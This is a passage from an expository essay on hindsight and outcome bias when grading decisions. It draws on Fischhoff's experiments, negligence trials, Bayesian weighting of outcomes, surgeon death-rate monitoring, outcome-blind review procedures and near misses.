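- Foreseeability: "I knew it would happen."

The evidence for this division is still sparse, as its proponents admit, but it is useful to a reviewer because an outcome can be inevitable without being foreseeable. Suppose a train derails because of a crack deep inside a rail, which no inspection could have found. A reviewer can correctly conclude that the derailment was bound to happen and also that nobody could have foreseen it. Because decision quality depends on what the decision maker could have known, an inflated sense of foreseeability distorts a reviewer's grade the most.

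The third component concerns only what people think they themselves would have known, but reviewers easily extend it to the person under review. In Fischhoff's third experiment, students' guesses about how other people would have answered closely resembled what students in the second experiment thought they would have answered themselves. A reviewer who feels "I would have seen it coming" is therefore likely to think the decision maker should have seen it too.

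Memory distortion matters mainly when a reviewer asks witnesses how worried they were at the time. A colleague who says she always had doubts about a project may be sincere but wrong, and only a note written before the result was known can show whether she had them.

Self-interest can also bias the decision maker and the reviewer in opposite directions. Roese and Vohs suggest that after a failure, people who felt in control tend to say they couldn't have seen it coming, which relieves them of blame, while bystanders are more likely to say they knew it would happen. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the Israeli election of 1999, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. In a review, the decision maker was in control and the reviewer is usually a bystander, so they may honestly disagree about how foreseeable a failure was. The decision maker's claim that nobody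 could have foreseen the failure is weak evidence that the reviewer has hindsight bias, since people say this even when the failure was easy to foresee.

### Why the past looks obvious

Fischhoff's preferred explanation was that people absorb a result into what they already know as soon as they hear it, which later researchers call *knowledge updating*. People who hear that a company's shares have risen think of its strengths, while those who hear that the shares have fallen think of its weaknesses. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people's spontaneous thoughts about a company mostly agreed with whichever result they had heard. The facts on the other side are still in memory, but people no longer think of them.

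People can show hindsight bias without learning the result. In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge* (Kreis, Pachur and Groß, 2021), 292 people estimated the populations of countries. Information that was only indirectly relevant to these estimates was enough to produce the bias, but irrelevant information was not. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which the new information also made people better at estimating things they had not yet been asked about. They had learned something useful and lost track of how little they had known before. In the same way, an investigator who has spent a year reading about similar accidents might overrate what was foreseeable in a new case, even without knowing how it ended.

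A second cause is *sense-making*, the search for a story that explains the result. Roese and Vohs give the example of a manager who hires someone with solid credentials and good references. The employee does poorly and loses the job after a year. Senior managers then review the file, find several "warning signs", and give the manager a bad appraisal. The signs may all be real, but the senior managers looked for them because they knew the employee had failed, and they probably did not search the files of successful employees for the same signs.

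In Fischhoff's first experiment, students rated a fact as more relevant when it helped explain the ending they had read. One such fact was that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who read no ending. Knowing that the British won makes the reverses look like lessons that led to the victory.

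According to Roese and Vohs, surprising results can increase hindsight bias if people find a satisfying explanation for them, even though remembering the surprise might be expected to protect against it. A thorough accident inquiry that clearly explains the cause may therefore leave readers more convinced than before that the accident was foreseeable.

The third cause is that people mistake how easily they can explain a result for how likely it was. In several studies, researchers asked people to think of either two or ten reasons for an outcome. People who had to find only two, which is easy, showed more hindsight bias than those who struggled to find ten. The difference disappeared when the researchers encouraged people to attribute the ease or difficulty to something else, such as the lighting in the room. The feeling of ease or difficulty seems to have affected their judgment separately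 from the reasons they found.

### How large the effect is

Two reviews of the research report averages that look very different. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of r = 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a mean effect size of d = 0.39, with a margin from 0.36 to 0.42. But r and d are different scales. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is:

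d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.34 / 0.985 ≈ 0.35

The two reviews nearly agree. On either figure, if one person who knows a result and one who does not are picked at random, the first will rate that result as more likely about 60% of the time. If knowing the result had no effect, this would be 50%. The equivalent figures for outcome bias in the replication of the bypass study were 71% and 78%, but the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

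Even 0.39 is probably too high an estimate for someone who reviews accidents. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for general-knowledge questions, like the one about the Eiffel Tower, than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Their average also leaves out comparisons with missing effect sizes. If most of those found no effect, the true average is lower.

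A small average shift can still change decisions when many people are close to a cut-off. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias might change nobody's decision in some conditions and the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people in others, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people learned about.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average d of 0.60. They also repeated a related experiment from 1977 with 608 people and found 0.40.

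Seda and colleagues (2025), in *A Preregistered Replication Study Of Fischhoff (1975)*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not. Combining all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12. The margin they print, from 0.07 to 0.37, is lopsided around that figure and may contain a misprint, but even its upper end is far below 0.60. The smaller sample cannot explain the gap. If they divided their participants evenly among five groups, as Fischhoff had done, each comparison would have had a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.60. The stories' neutral endings cannot explain it either, since neutral endings usually produce a larger bias.

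The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, may not be independent of the one by Seda and colleagues. Pinto also combined the experiment with questions about depressive symptoms, and reported the lack of a difference in almost the same words. Counting the two as one failure is safer until someone shows that they used different participants. That leaves one large success and one clear failure. The translation, the choice of story or how carefully people read could explain the difference. Together with the two reviews, this suggests that the bias is real but that its size depends heavily on the setting.

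Some specialists now doubt that hindsight bias is as general as they once assumed. Scientists often preregister their studies, recording their predictions and planned analyses before seeing the data, partly to stop themselves from thinking afterwards that they had expected the results all along. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports a 2026 study in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues surveyed 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Preregistration was almost uncorrelated with how expected the researchers said their results were (r = −0.01). Blank's team concluded that the field had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The survey is only indirect evidence, though, because nobody knew how expected the results had seemed before the data came in.

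Fischhoff is more confident in his own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which reports the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings and links it to practical problems in patent evaluation, clinical diagnosis and safety engineering. He treats it as a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much an event has taught them. People who think the past held no surprises have little reason to prepare for future ones.

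### When foreseeability decides liability

In a negligence case, the verdict can depend entirely on how likely an accident seemed beforehand. American courts often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, built an experiment in which everything except P was fixed.

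In one experiment, 76 Stanford students watched a slide show with a 30-minute recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1,000,000, so the operator was worth the money only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

The evidence left room for disagreement. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years. It had never risen as high as the new bridge, but ice or a loose boat might dam the water under it. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector said it had happened four or five times in 40 years but couldn't remember the occasions.

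Some students heard this evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. Others heard nearly identical testimony at a trial. The city had decided against an operator, and in the bridge's first winter a barge and some ice had lodged under it and flooded a bakery. The judge told these students to consider only the information available when the city made its decision.

In the planning-meeting group, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. In the trial group, 15 of 26 (58%) held the city liable for not hiring the operator. In a third group, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine how events could have gone differently, but 14 of 25 (56%) still found against the city.

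A small increase in the students' estimates of the risk was enough to produce this difference. The averages that Kamin and Rachlinski give imply a mean estimate of about 9% before the flood and 13% after it. Because these lie on either side of the 10% line, the share of students who thought the city needed an operator more than doubled. When a reviewer applies a strict threshold, a modest bias can lead to a very different verdict.

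Outcome bias could also have contributed. The estimates clustered on either side of 10%, and Kamin and Rachlinski concede that students might have first decided whether the city was liable and then picked a number to match. If so, some of them may have blamed the city simply because the bakery flooded. The trial, unlike the meeting, may also have encouraged thoughts of blame. The judge did not mention the burden of proof, which normally favours the defendant, so real juries might find against the city less often.

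Real jurors also deliberate together, and when Kamin and Rachlinski wrote, nobody had established how deliberation affects hindsight bias. But they point out that most civil suits settle before trial, so lawyers and clients working individually determine many of the results. Courts also can't assume that experience protects people from the bias. Roese and Vohs note that the 1991 review found less hindsight bias among experts, while the 2004 review, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between the two.

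If courts regularly overestimate the probability of harm, potential defendants will learn to spend more on precautions than the risk justifies. Roese and Vohs describe a similar effect inside organisations, where people become wary of new projects because they expect blame for problems nobody could have foreseen.

### Hedden's defence of hindsight

Hedden argues that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is a sensible inference. Let *H* be the result that occurred, and let *S* be the claim that the evidence available beforehand strongly supported *H*. On his definition, a reviewer has hindsight bias if learning *H* makes *S* seem more probable:

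P(*S* | *H*) > P(*S*)

He offers two separate arguments that this is often rational. One concerns evidence that the reviewer has not seen:

1. A reviewer rarely has all the evidence that the decision maker had.
2. Evidence is more likely to point towards the truth than away from it.
3. Therefore, learning that *H* happened should make the reviewer more confident that the unseen evidence pointed towards *H*.

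Hedden defends the second premise by saying that anyone who denies it has little reason to trust evidence about anything. There are exceptions, such as when someone has planted misleading clues.

The other argument applies even if the reviewer has seen everything:

1. A reviewer can have all the evidence and still be unsure how strongly it supports *H*.
2. Learning that the evidence strongly supports *H* should make the reviewer more confident of *H*. In symbols, P(*H* | *S*) > P(*H*).
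3. If *S* makes *H* more probable, then *H* makes *S* more probable, because both statements mean that P(*H* and *S*) > P(*H*) × P(*S*).
4. Therefore, learning *H* should make the reviewer more confident of *S*.

Hedden's clearest example is a very hard logic problem. Someone knows that a set of true premises proves either a claim or its opposite, but can't work out which. If they then learn that the claim is true, they should conclude that the premises prove it.

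One objection is that a perfectly rational person would never be unsure what the evidence supports, so the second argument only excuses a different failing. Hedden replies that even perfect reasoners should sometimes doubt themselves. Suppose such a person completes a correct proof, then hears that someone has put a drug in her coffee that makes 99% of people commit subtle errors without noticing. She would be unreasonable to assume that she is in the immune 1%. Besides, real reviewers are not perfect reasoners and need a sensible way to handle their uncertainty.

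Hedden accepts that hindsight bias can be irrational, because people may shift their estimates too far or for bad reasons, such as protecting their self-esteem. But he thinks that keeping results from jurors could make their verdicts less accurate.

The psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth had already conceded that learning a result can justify revising a probability. They imagined drawing two red balls and two blue ones from an urn of unknown mixture, and then another blue one. The chance of blue was 50% before the last draw, and it is right to put it higher afterwards. But they suspected that in real life people mostly use hindsight to make events seem less surprising than they were.

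The shifts in Fischhoff's first experiment are small enough that they could be rational, so the experiment cannot settle whether the students were biased. Suppose a student is unsure how strongly the passage supports an ending, but would use the correct level of support as the ending's probability if they knew it. Learning that the ending happened should then raise the student's estimate of that support by the variance of the possible levels divided by their mean. With four endings, the mean is 25% on average, so a rise of 10.8 points requires a standard deviation of about 16 points. That much doubt is reasonable after reading 150 words about an obscure war. Most of the endings the students were told had happened were false, but this doesn't make the shifts irrational, since the students had no reason to disbelieve them.

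Hedden's argument is harder to apply when the question has an answer that researchers can check. In the third experiment, students guessed what probabilities earlier groups had given without knowing the ending, and Fischhoff had those groups' answers. Among the students who were told an ending, the fair comparison uses only those told the true one, because the others had been misled. Across the four stories, the earlier groups had given the true endings an average probability of 25.5%. Students who did not know the endings guessed 25.1%, while those who did guessed 33.9%. A sound inference from the ending should not have made their guesses worse. This is the right kind of test, but four stories, with 16 to 21 students guessing in each group, are not much evidence.

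The study of Nixon's trips is a test of the same kind, because each person's original forecast was on paper. The essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends Hedden's reasoning to such cases, arguing that people who trust their own judgment but are unsure what they thought should take the fact that something happened as a sign that they expected it. That can justify adjusting a vague memory somewhat. But well-judged adjustments would bring memories closer to the written forecasts on average, and these people's memories erred systematically toward what had happened. They seem to have trusted their judgment more than it deserved, since too many of the events they had called nearly impossible took place.

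Neither of Hedden's arguments applies to Baron and Hershey's roulette story, because the reader knows the odds and there is no hidden evidence about a fair wheel. But the story measures outcome bias, so it cannot show that people misjudge what was foreseeable.

The flood trial is more open to Hedden's challenge. A student who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 15% starts with an estimate of 10%. After a flood in the first winter, the estimate should rise to 12.5%, close to the average at the trial. But the judge asked how likely the flood was given the information the city had, and the legal test is whether the city took reasonable care. At the planning meeting, 19 of 25 students would not have hired the operator, which is a direct measure of what reasonable people would have done. Even if the jurors learned something true about the river from the flood, it is hard to call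 the city careless for making the same choice.

A legal essay, *Hindsight Evidence*, agrees with Hedden that bad outcomes can be evidence of bad decisions. It proposes that courts should decide how much weight an outcome deserves, and whether a jury should hear about it, much as they do with other evidence that might prejudice a verdict.

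## Working out what a result can fairly tell the reviewer

A court that admits a bad outcome as evidence still has to decide how much weight to give it. According to probability theory, a result should change a decision's grade only to the extent that the result is more likely after a bad decision than after a good one, given everything else in the file. If a patient's death was equally likely after a good or a bad decision, it should not affect the physician's grade.

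### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let *C* be the claim that a decision was careless, *F* everything else the reviewer knows about it, and *R* the result. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(*C* | *R*, *F*) / P(not *C* | *R*, *F*) = P(*C* | *F*) / P(not *C* | *F*) × P(*R* | *C*, *F*) / P(*R* | not *C*, *F*)

- The left-hand side is the *posterior odds*, the odds of carelessness once the reviewer knows the result.
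- The first fraction on the right is the *prior odds*, the odds of carelessness based on the rest of the file.
- The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often careless and careful decisions lead to this result.

Suppose careful physicians always check whether a patient is fit enough for surgery, and 8% of the patients they send to surgery die. Careless physicians skip the check, so they send some patients who are too frail, and 16% of those they send die. One physician in ten is careless, and the file doesn't show whether the physician under review checked. The prior odds of carelessness are 1 to 9. If the patient dies, the likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, so the odds become 2 to 9 and the chance of carelessness rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. If the patient lives, the ratio is 0.84 / 0.92, or about 0.91, and the chance falls to about 9%.

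So even after a death, the chance that the physician was careful is 82%. People can easily miss this if they reason that carelessness doubles the death rate, so a death probably means carelessness. Krueger (2020), in *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, describes this mistake as a form of the base-rate fallacy, in which people blame an effect on a powerful cause that is too rare to be the most likely explanation.

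A reviewer can use the same numbers to estimate roughly how far a grade should move. If a careful decision deserves 2 and a careless one −2 on Baron and Hershey's scale from −3 to 3, the average weighted by the probability of each is 1.63 after a survival and 1.27 after a death, a difference of 0.36. In the replication of the bypass study, the physician's grade differed by 1.36 between the two outcomes, almost four times as much, although those readers had been told the risk and had much less reason to suspect a hidden mistake. Other assumptions would give different figures, but carelessness would have to be much more common or much deadlier to justify a difference that large.

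The rule does not include the severity of the result. If a disaster follows 1 in 10,000 careful decisions and 2 in 10,000 careless ones, its likelihood ratio is 2, the same as for the deaths in the example. Baron and Hershey accept that the severity of an accident can be a clue to how negligent somebody was, but this holds only where greater negligence makes severe accidents disproportionately common.

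The details of a result often matter more than whether it was good or bad. Suppose a patient dies of a reaction to a drug that her chart lists as an allergy, and the file doesn't show whether the physician read the chart. If this happens to one patient in 10,000 under careful physicians and 50 in 10,000 under careless ones, a reviewer who had put the chance of carelessness at 10% should raise it to 85%. If she dies because an earthquake cut the power during the operation, the estimate should stay at 10%, because that death is equally likely under either kind of physician.

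### What the rest of the file changes

Direct evidence of how someone decided is usually more informative than the result. Suppose careful physicians leave a note of the fitness check in 95% of cases, and careless ones, who sometimes tick the box without looking, in 40%. A missing note has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, so it alone raises the chance of carelessness from 10% to 57%, whereas the death alone raised it only to 18%. If the note is there and the patient dies, the chance is about 9%, slightly below the initial 10%.

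Now suppose the reviewer can confirm that the physician made the check, what it showed, and why the operation seemed worthwhile. In that case, this patient's risk was 8%, whatever the physician does on other days. The likelihood ratio is 1, so neither death nor survival should change the grade.

Krueger is stricter, arguing that a reviewer must ignore the outcome because, by definition, it comes after the decision. He is right that the grade measures the decision and not its outcome, but the outcome can still be evidence of how good the decision was. An exam result, for example, can help a teacher judge how much a student studied. Krueger's own article sets out Bayes' theorem as the way to reason from effects back to causes.

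Many people seem to grade decisions as though there were never any record of the decision maker's reasoning. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that people start from an unspoken assumption that they cannot know what the decision maker was thinking, so they judge by the outcome instead. Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing people's attention to the decision maker's intentions before they graded the decision reduced outcome bias.

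### How evidence builds up

A single result is weak evidence, but a long record can be strong. If one physician is either careful every time or careless every time, and the results are independent, the reviewer can multiply the likelihood ratios. Each death doubles the odds of carelessness and each survival multiplies them by 0.91, so it takes between seven and eight survivals to cancel one death. Starting from a 10% chance of carelessness, typical records lead to these conclusions:

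| Decisions reviewed | Deaths typical of a careful physician | Chance of carelessness | Deaths typical of a careless physician | Chance of carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 5% | 4 | 21% |
| 50 | 4 | 3% | 8 | 38% |
| 100 | 8 | 0.7% | 16 | 78% |

After 50 decisions, a physician with twice the proper death rate is still more likely to be careful than careless.

A reviewer who wants a fixed test can work out in advance how many cases it needs. Suppose the test may wrongly flag 5% of careful physicians and should catch 80% of careless ones. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the American standards agency's statistics handbook, explains how to derive the number by approximating the spread of results with a bell curve. For a test that looks only for death rates above 8%, the calculation is:

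*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.08 × 0.92) + 0.842 × √(0.16 × 0.84)) / (0.16 − 0.08)]² ≈ 89

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. In practice, the reviewer would need about 90 comparable cases and would flag anyone with 12 or more deaths. This assumes everyone agrees that 8% is the proper rate. Comparing two physicians when neither rate is known takes about 200 cases each.

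A flag is a reason to read a physician's files, but it doesn't show that the physician is careless. If 100 of 1,000 physicians were careless, the test would flag 80 careless physicians and about 45 careful ones. More than a third of those flagged would have done nothing wrong.

The reviewer needs more than 90 cases if the cases are not independent. An overseer might approve ten database changes that all rely on the same faulty backup. If the backup fails, the reviewer sees ten bad results but learns about only one problem. For groups of *m* cases, where results in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the reviewer needs about 170 cases.

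Differences in case difficulty can mislead a reviewer even more. A careful physician who accepts sicker patients might have a death rate of 12%. A reviewer who knows to use that rate as the standard needs about 440 cases to tell it from 16%. But if the reviewer doesn't know this and keeps using 8%, extra cases make the problem worse, because a long record will eventually seem to prove that the physician is careless. A physician whose patients are sick enough can reach 16% without making any mistakes, and then the reviewer can't distinguish skill from carelessness, however many deaths are counted, without adjusting for each patient's risk.

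### Surgeons' death rates

England's National Health Service began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in June 2013. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how likely these figures were to expose a dangerous surgeon. For colon cancer operations, the national death rate within 90 days was 3%, and the median surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years. With that many operations, a surgeon whose true death rate was 9% had only about a 20% chance of being flagged as abnormal. Raising that chance to 90% would take more than 200 operations.

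Surgeons are harder to judge by their patients' deaths when the operation is safer. After hip replacements, 0.4% of patients died, and surgeons had an average of 48 operations on record. At those numbers, fewer than 20 in 100 surgeons with five times the normal death rate would stand out. For thyroid surgery, with a death rate of 0.08%, Harrison and colleagues doubt that a surgeon could do enough operations in a career to give a good chance of detecting even a fivefold excess. They examined six procedures involving roughly 3,000 surgeons, and the official figures classed all but one surgeon as acceptable.

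An acceptable record is only weak evidence that a surgeon is safe. Suppose one colon surgeon in 20 really had triple the normal death rate. About 80% of these surgeons would have an acceptable record, and so would 97.5% of ordinary surgeons. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.975, or 0.82, so by Bayes' rule an acceptable record lowers the chance that a surgeon is dangerous only from 5% to 4.1%. An abnormal record has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.025, or 8, which raises the chance to 30% and makes the record worth investigating.

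A surgeon's death rate may not reveal poor performance if the surgeon does few operations. Kate Walker and colleagues called this danger "false complacency" in a study summarised in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013). Heart surgeons do around 100 operations a year, while a typical bowel cancer surgeon does about ten. With three years of data, about three-quarters of heart surgeons had enough cases for poor performance to show, compared with 17% of bowel cancer surgeons.

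Both teams recommend measuring outcomes that happen more often than death, which can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. The test described above needs about 22 cases if carelessness doubles the rate of a complication from 24% to 48%, but nearly 1,000 if it doubles a rate of 0.8%. A common outcome helps only if carelessness affects it, however. Patient satisfaction is easy to collect, for instance, but Harrison and colleagues warn that it probably depends more on the hospital than on the surgeon.

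They also suggest pooling rare outcomes by hospital. This gives enough cases to detect a problem, but not to tell who is responsible, and capable colleagues can hide a weak surgeon by compensating for them. Harrison and colleagues suggest finding weak surgeons through regular appraisals and feedback from coworkers. They also prefer to track results case by case as they come in, which catches a decline sooner but means reviewing more surgeons who are performing well.

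### Hidden and misreported information

Baron and Hershey also list situations in which outcomes deserve weight, chiefly when the decision maker knew important things that the reviewer does not. In an earlier study by Mitchell and Kalb, for example, nurses read about poor work by other nurses, such as leaving a bed railing down, and were told either that the patient fell out of bed or that nothing happened. Those who read about a bad outcome judged that it had been more likely. This could be hindsight bias, but Baron and Hershey point out that it could also be a fair inference, because a patient who falls out of bed is more likely to have been confused or restless, and the nurse on duty could have seen that.

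In the extreme case, where the reviewer knows only the result, Baron and Hershey think it is reasonable to start from the hypothesis that a disaster such as a space shuttle accident came from a bad decision. That hypothesis should lead to an inquiry, and once the inquiry has gathered information about the decision, the result should count for much less.

The result should count for more if the decision maker wrote the file and has something to hide. A careless physician who expects a review can write notes as reassuring as a careful one's. The notes then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, while the death still has a ratio of about 2. Baron and Hershey say that outcomes are especially useful when people are motivated to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Some results also directly expose a false report. If an overseer wrote that a backup existed, and someone tries to restore it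 and finds nothing there, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation for the lost data.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, returned to the question of when judging by results is justified. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, reports that they criticised existing research for failing to establish that judging by results was a bias. Lipshitz objected that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". In the ordinary form of this fallacy, someone reasons that because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, it must have rained. A probabilistic version would be that because bad decisions tend to end badly and this one ended badly, it was probably a bad decision.

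Bayes' rule shows that that reasoning is only partly sound. A bad result raises the probability of a bad decision whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1, but a bad decision becomes more likely than not only if the ratio is large enough to overcome the prior odds. In the example of the careless physicians, the probability rose from 10% to 18%, so a bad decision was still unlikely. Lipshitz added that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether doing so is a bias.

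Results are also useful when ability is hidden, especially for someone who must choose the same kind of expert repeatedly. Family doctors cannot watch the surgeons they recommend, but they see how their patients recover. McCarthy and Richards-Shubik (2026), in *Learning and the Efficiency of Expert Referrals*, studied 4.5 million joint replacements and found that American primary care physicians change their referrals in response to their own patients' outcomes. They are right to do so, but they still know too little. One doctor's own patients are a small sample, as the surgeons' death rates suggest. With full information, about a quarter of patients would go to a different specialist, and outcomes would improve slightly.

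A reviewer who draws inferences from results should apply the same likelihood ratio to everyone. Sarsons (2017) found in *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market* that after a patient died, physicians cut referrals to a female surgeon more than to a male one. After a good outcome, their opinion of a man rose more than their opinion of a woman. Different starting beliefs could explain either finding alone, because the same evidence moves an uncertain opinion further than a firm one, but they do not easily explain both. A physician who was less certain about women should generally respond more strongly to both their successes and their failures. It looks more as if physicians treated the same result as stronger or weaker evidence depending on the surgeon's gender.

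### This decision and the next one

A result can also reveal something about the world that nobody knew beforehand. That knowledge applies to future decisions but doesn't change the rating of the past one. Baron and Hershey note that people can learn this way only from a series of similar decisions with an unknown probability, so it is possible with their mystery deck but not with the ordinary deck.

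Most real probabilities fall somewhere between the two decks, and how much one result should change them depends on how much evidence supports them. If the 8% risk of dying from a bypass comes from 80 deaths in 1,000 operations, one more death raises it to 81 in 1,001, or 8.1%, and the next patient should get the same advice. If a hospital has done the operation only 12 times, with one death, and the 13th patient dies, the rate rises from 8% to 15%. The physician may still have been right to recommend surgery to that patient, but would be wrong to quote the next one an 8% risk.

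*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) analyses a walker who repeatedly chooses between a short path that may have a snake on it and a long, safe detour. The walker does not know how likely a snake is, and learns more only by taking the short path. Suppose the chance is either 5% or 25%, and both seem equally likely. Suppose also that the short path is worth taking if the risk is below 18%. The average risk is 15%, so the walker should take the short path. If a snake appears, the higher figure becomes five times as probable as the lower one, and the estimated risk rises to about 22%. From then on the walker should take the detour, although the short path was the right choice the first time.

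A safe walk only makes the short path look safer, so a rational walker who starts on it can switch to the detour only after a bad result. The switch can therefore be rational even if it looks like an overreaction to one frightening event. *Rationally Biased Learning* also shows that such a walker will tend to overestimate an unlikely danger after giving up the short path. If the true risk is 5%, a walker on the detour never gets the evidence to correct the estimate of 22%. An organisation that bans a practice after one accident may be in the same position. The ban can be sensible given what the organisation knows and still rest on an exaggerated risk that nobody can check.

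The drawbridge in Duluth fits this pattern. Even if the city was right to do without an operator in the first winter, it might be careless to do without one after the flood. A reviewer therefore needs to ask separately whether the decision was bad and whether the next one like it should be different, because the answer can be "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

### The cost of ignoring results

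Reviewers who have learned about outcome bias may overcorrect and treat every failure as bad luck. For example, one of the physicians described earlier, whose files do not show whether they made the fitness check, might have lost five of 20 patients. Each death considered alone raises the chance of carelessness from 10% to 18%, so a fair-minded reviewer could excuse all five. But the five deaths and 15 survivals together raise it to 48%, and a careful physician would lose five or more patients out of 20 less than 2% of the time. The reviewer who excuses every death wrongly goes back to 10% before each new case, and with that method nobody's record could ever become bad enough to investigate.

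In *The outcome effect*, Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) review research on how evaluators respond to results and ask how to get them to use the relevant information in outcomes without misusing the rest. Part of the answer is to give no weight to a single well-documented result but still record it. A likelihood ratio of 1 depends on the file being complete and the reviewer having understood it, which Hedden's argument gives some reason to doubt. If 90 files all describe careful decisions with an 8% risk and 16% of the patients die, the reviewer should stop trusting the files. The physicians may be leaving something out, the 8% may be wrong for these patients, or the reviewer's idea of a careful decision may be mistaken.

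## Choosing cases and grading them before the result is shown

A hospital can discover that 16% of its patients are dying instead of the expected 8% only if somebody also counts the patients who lived. Many reviews never count them. A committee asks for a file because something went wrong, so its members know the result before they start reading. They have no reason to ask for the files of similar decisions that turned out well.

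A better review follows this order:

1. Choose cases by a rule that takes no account of how they turned out.
2. Rebuild each file as it stood at the moment of decision.
3. Have a reviewer who does not know the result grade the decision.
4. Show the reviewer the result.
5. Record any change of grade and the reason for it.

Reviewers grade each decision before seeing its result because they cannot unlearn the result once they know it. They still look at the result afterward, since it may reveal something that the file left out.

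### What a review of failures misses

Suppose physicians decide to operate on 1,000 patients. As in the earlier example, one decision in ten is careless, and 8% of patients die after a careful decision and 16% after a careless one. Then 72 patients die after careful decisions and 16 after careless ones. A committee that reads only the files of the 88 patients who died can find at most 16 of the 100 careless decisions. It misses the other 84 because those patients survived, and the physicians who made those decisions may conclude that the fitness check is a waste of time.

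The committee also can't tell from the deaths alone which habits are dangerous. Suppose physicians made up their minds in under ten minutes in 60 of the 88 fatal cases and in 620 of the 912 cases where the patient lived. The death rate was then 8.8% after both quick and slow decisions, but a committee that saw only the fatal cases could wrongly blame haste.

Adding successful cases does not solve the problem if reviewers know that they succeeded. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave six invented cases to 62 doctors who supervise trainees in general practice in the Netherlands. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lungs. The trainee makes the same omission in both versions of the case, but in one, antibiotics cure the patient, and in the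 other, the patient gets worse because there was a clot. Supervisors scored the trainees from 1 to 10, with 6 as the lowest pass. Across the six cases, the average score was 6.26, a pass, when the patient did well and 5.25, a fail, when the patient did badly.

Patient Safety Learning's *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians’ assessment of care quality* (2019) summarises a similar survey of doctors who reviewed case notes. In some cases, the doctors were much more critical of the same care when the patient died. The summary also warns that reviewers may fail to learn from errors when the patient survives.

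### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which luck helped prevent a failure. It leaves no damage, so it rarely leads to a review, although it can reveal as much about a decision as an accident would. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and the ratings were clearly different only after a failure.

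In a second set of experiments, people who knew about near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. The researchers considered whether the riskier choices could reflect sensible learning, since surviving a danger is some evidence that it is small. But a lucky escape is no reason to take more risk if the estimate has not changed.

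Pilots seem to make the same mistake. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes an experiment in which 142 pilots read stories about colleagues who took off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The participants treated close calls much like flights that had gone safely, although a close call may need far more luck to end well.

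How people describe a near miss affects what they do next. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines why people are so often unprepared for familiar hazards such as hurricanes. Dillon explains on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk, that people who see a near miss as a disaster they avoided tend to think the system is resilient and take fewer precautions against the next one. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to notice how vulnerable they were. A reviewer should therefore record what nearly happened and which piece of luck prevented it, because writing "no harm done", though accurate, encourages readers to think the system is resilient.

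### Random samples and samples by stakes

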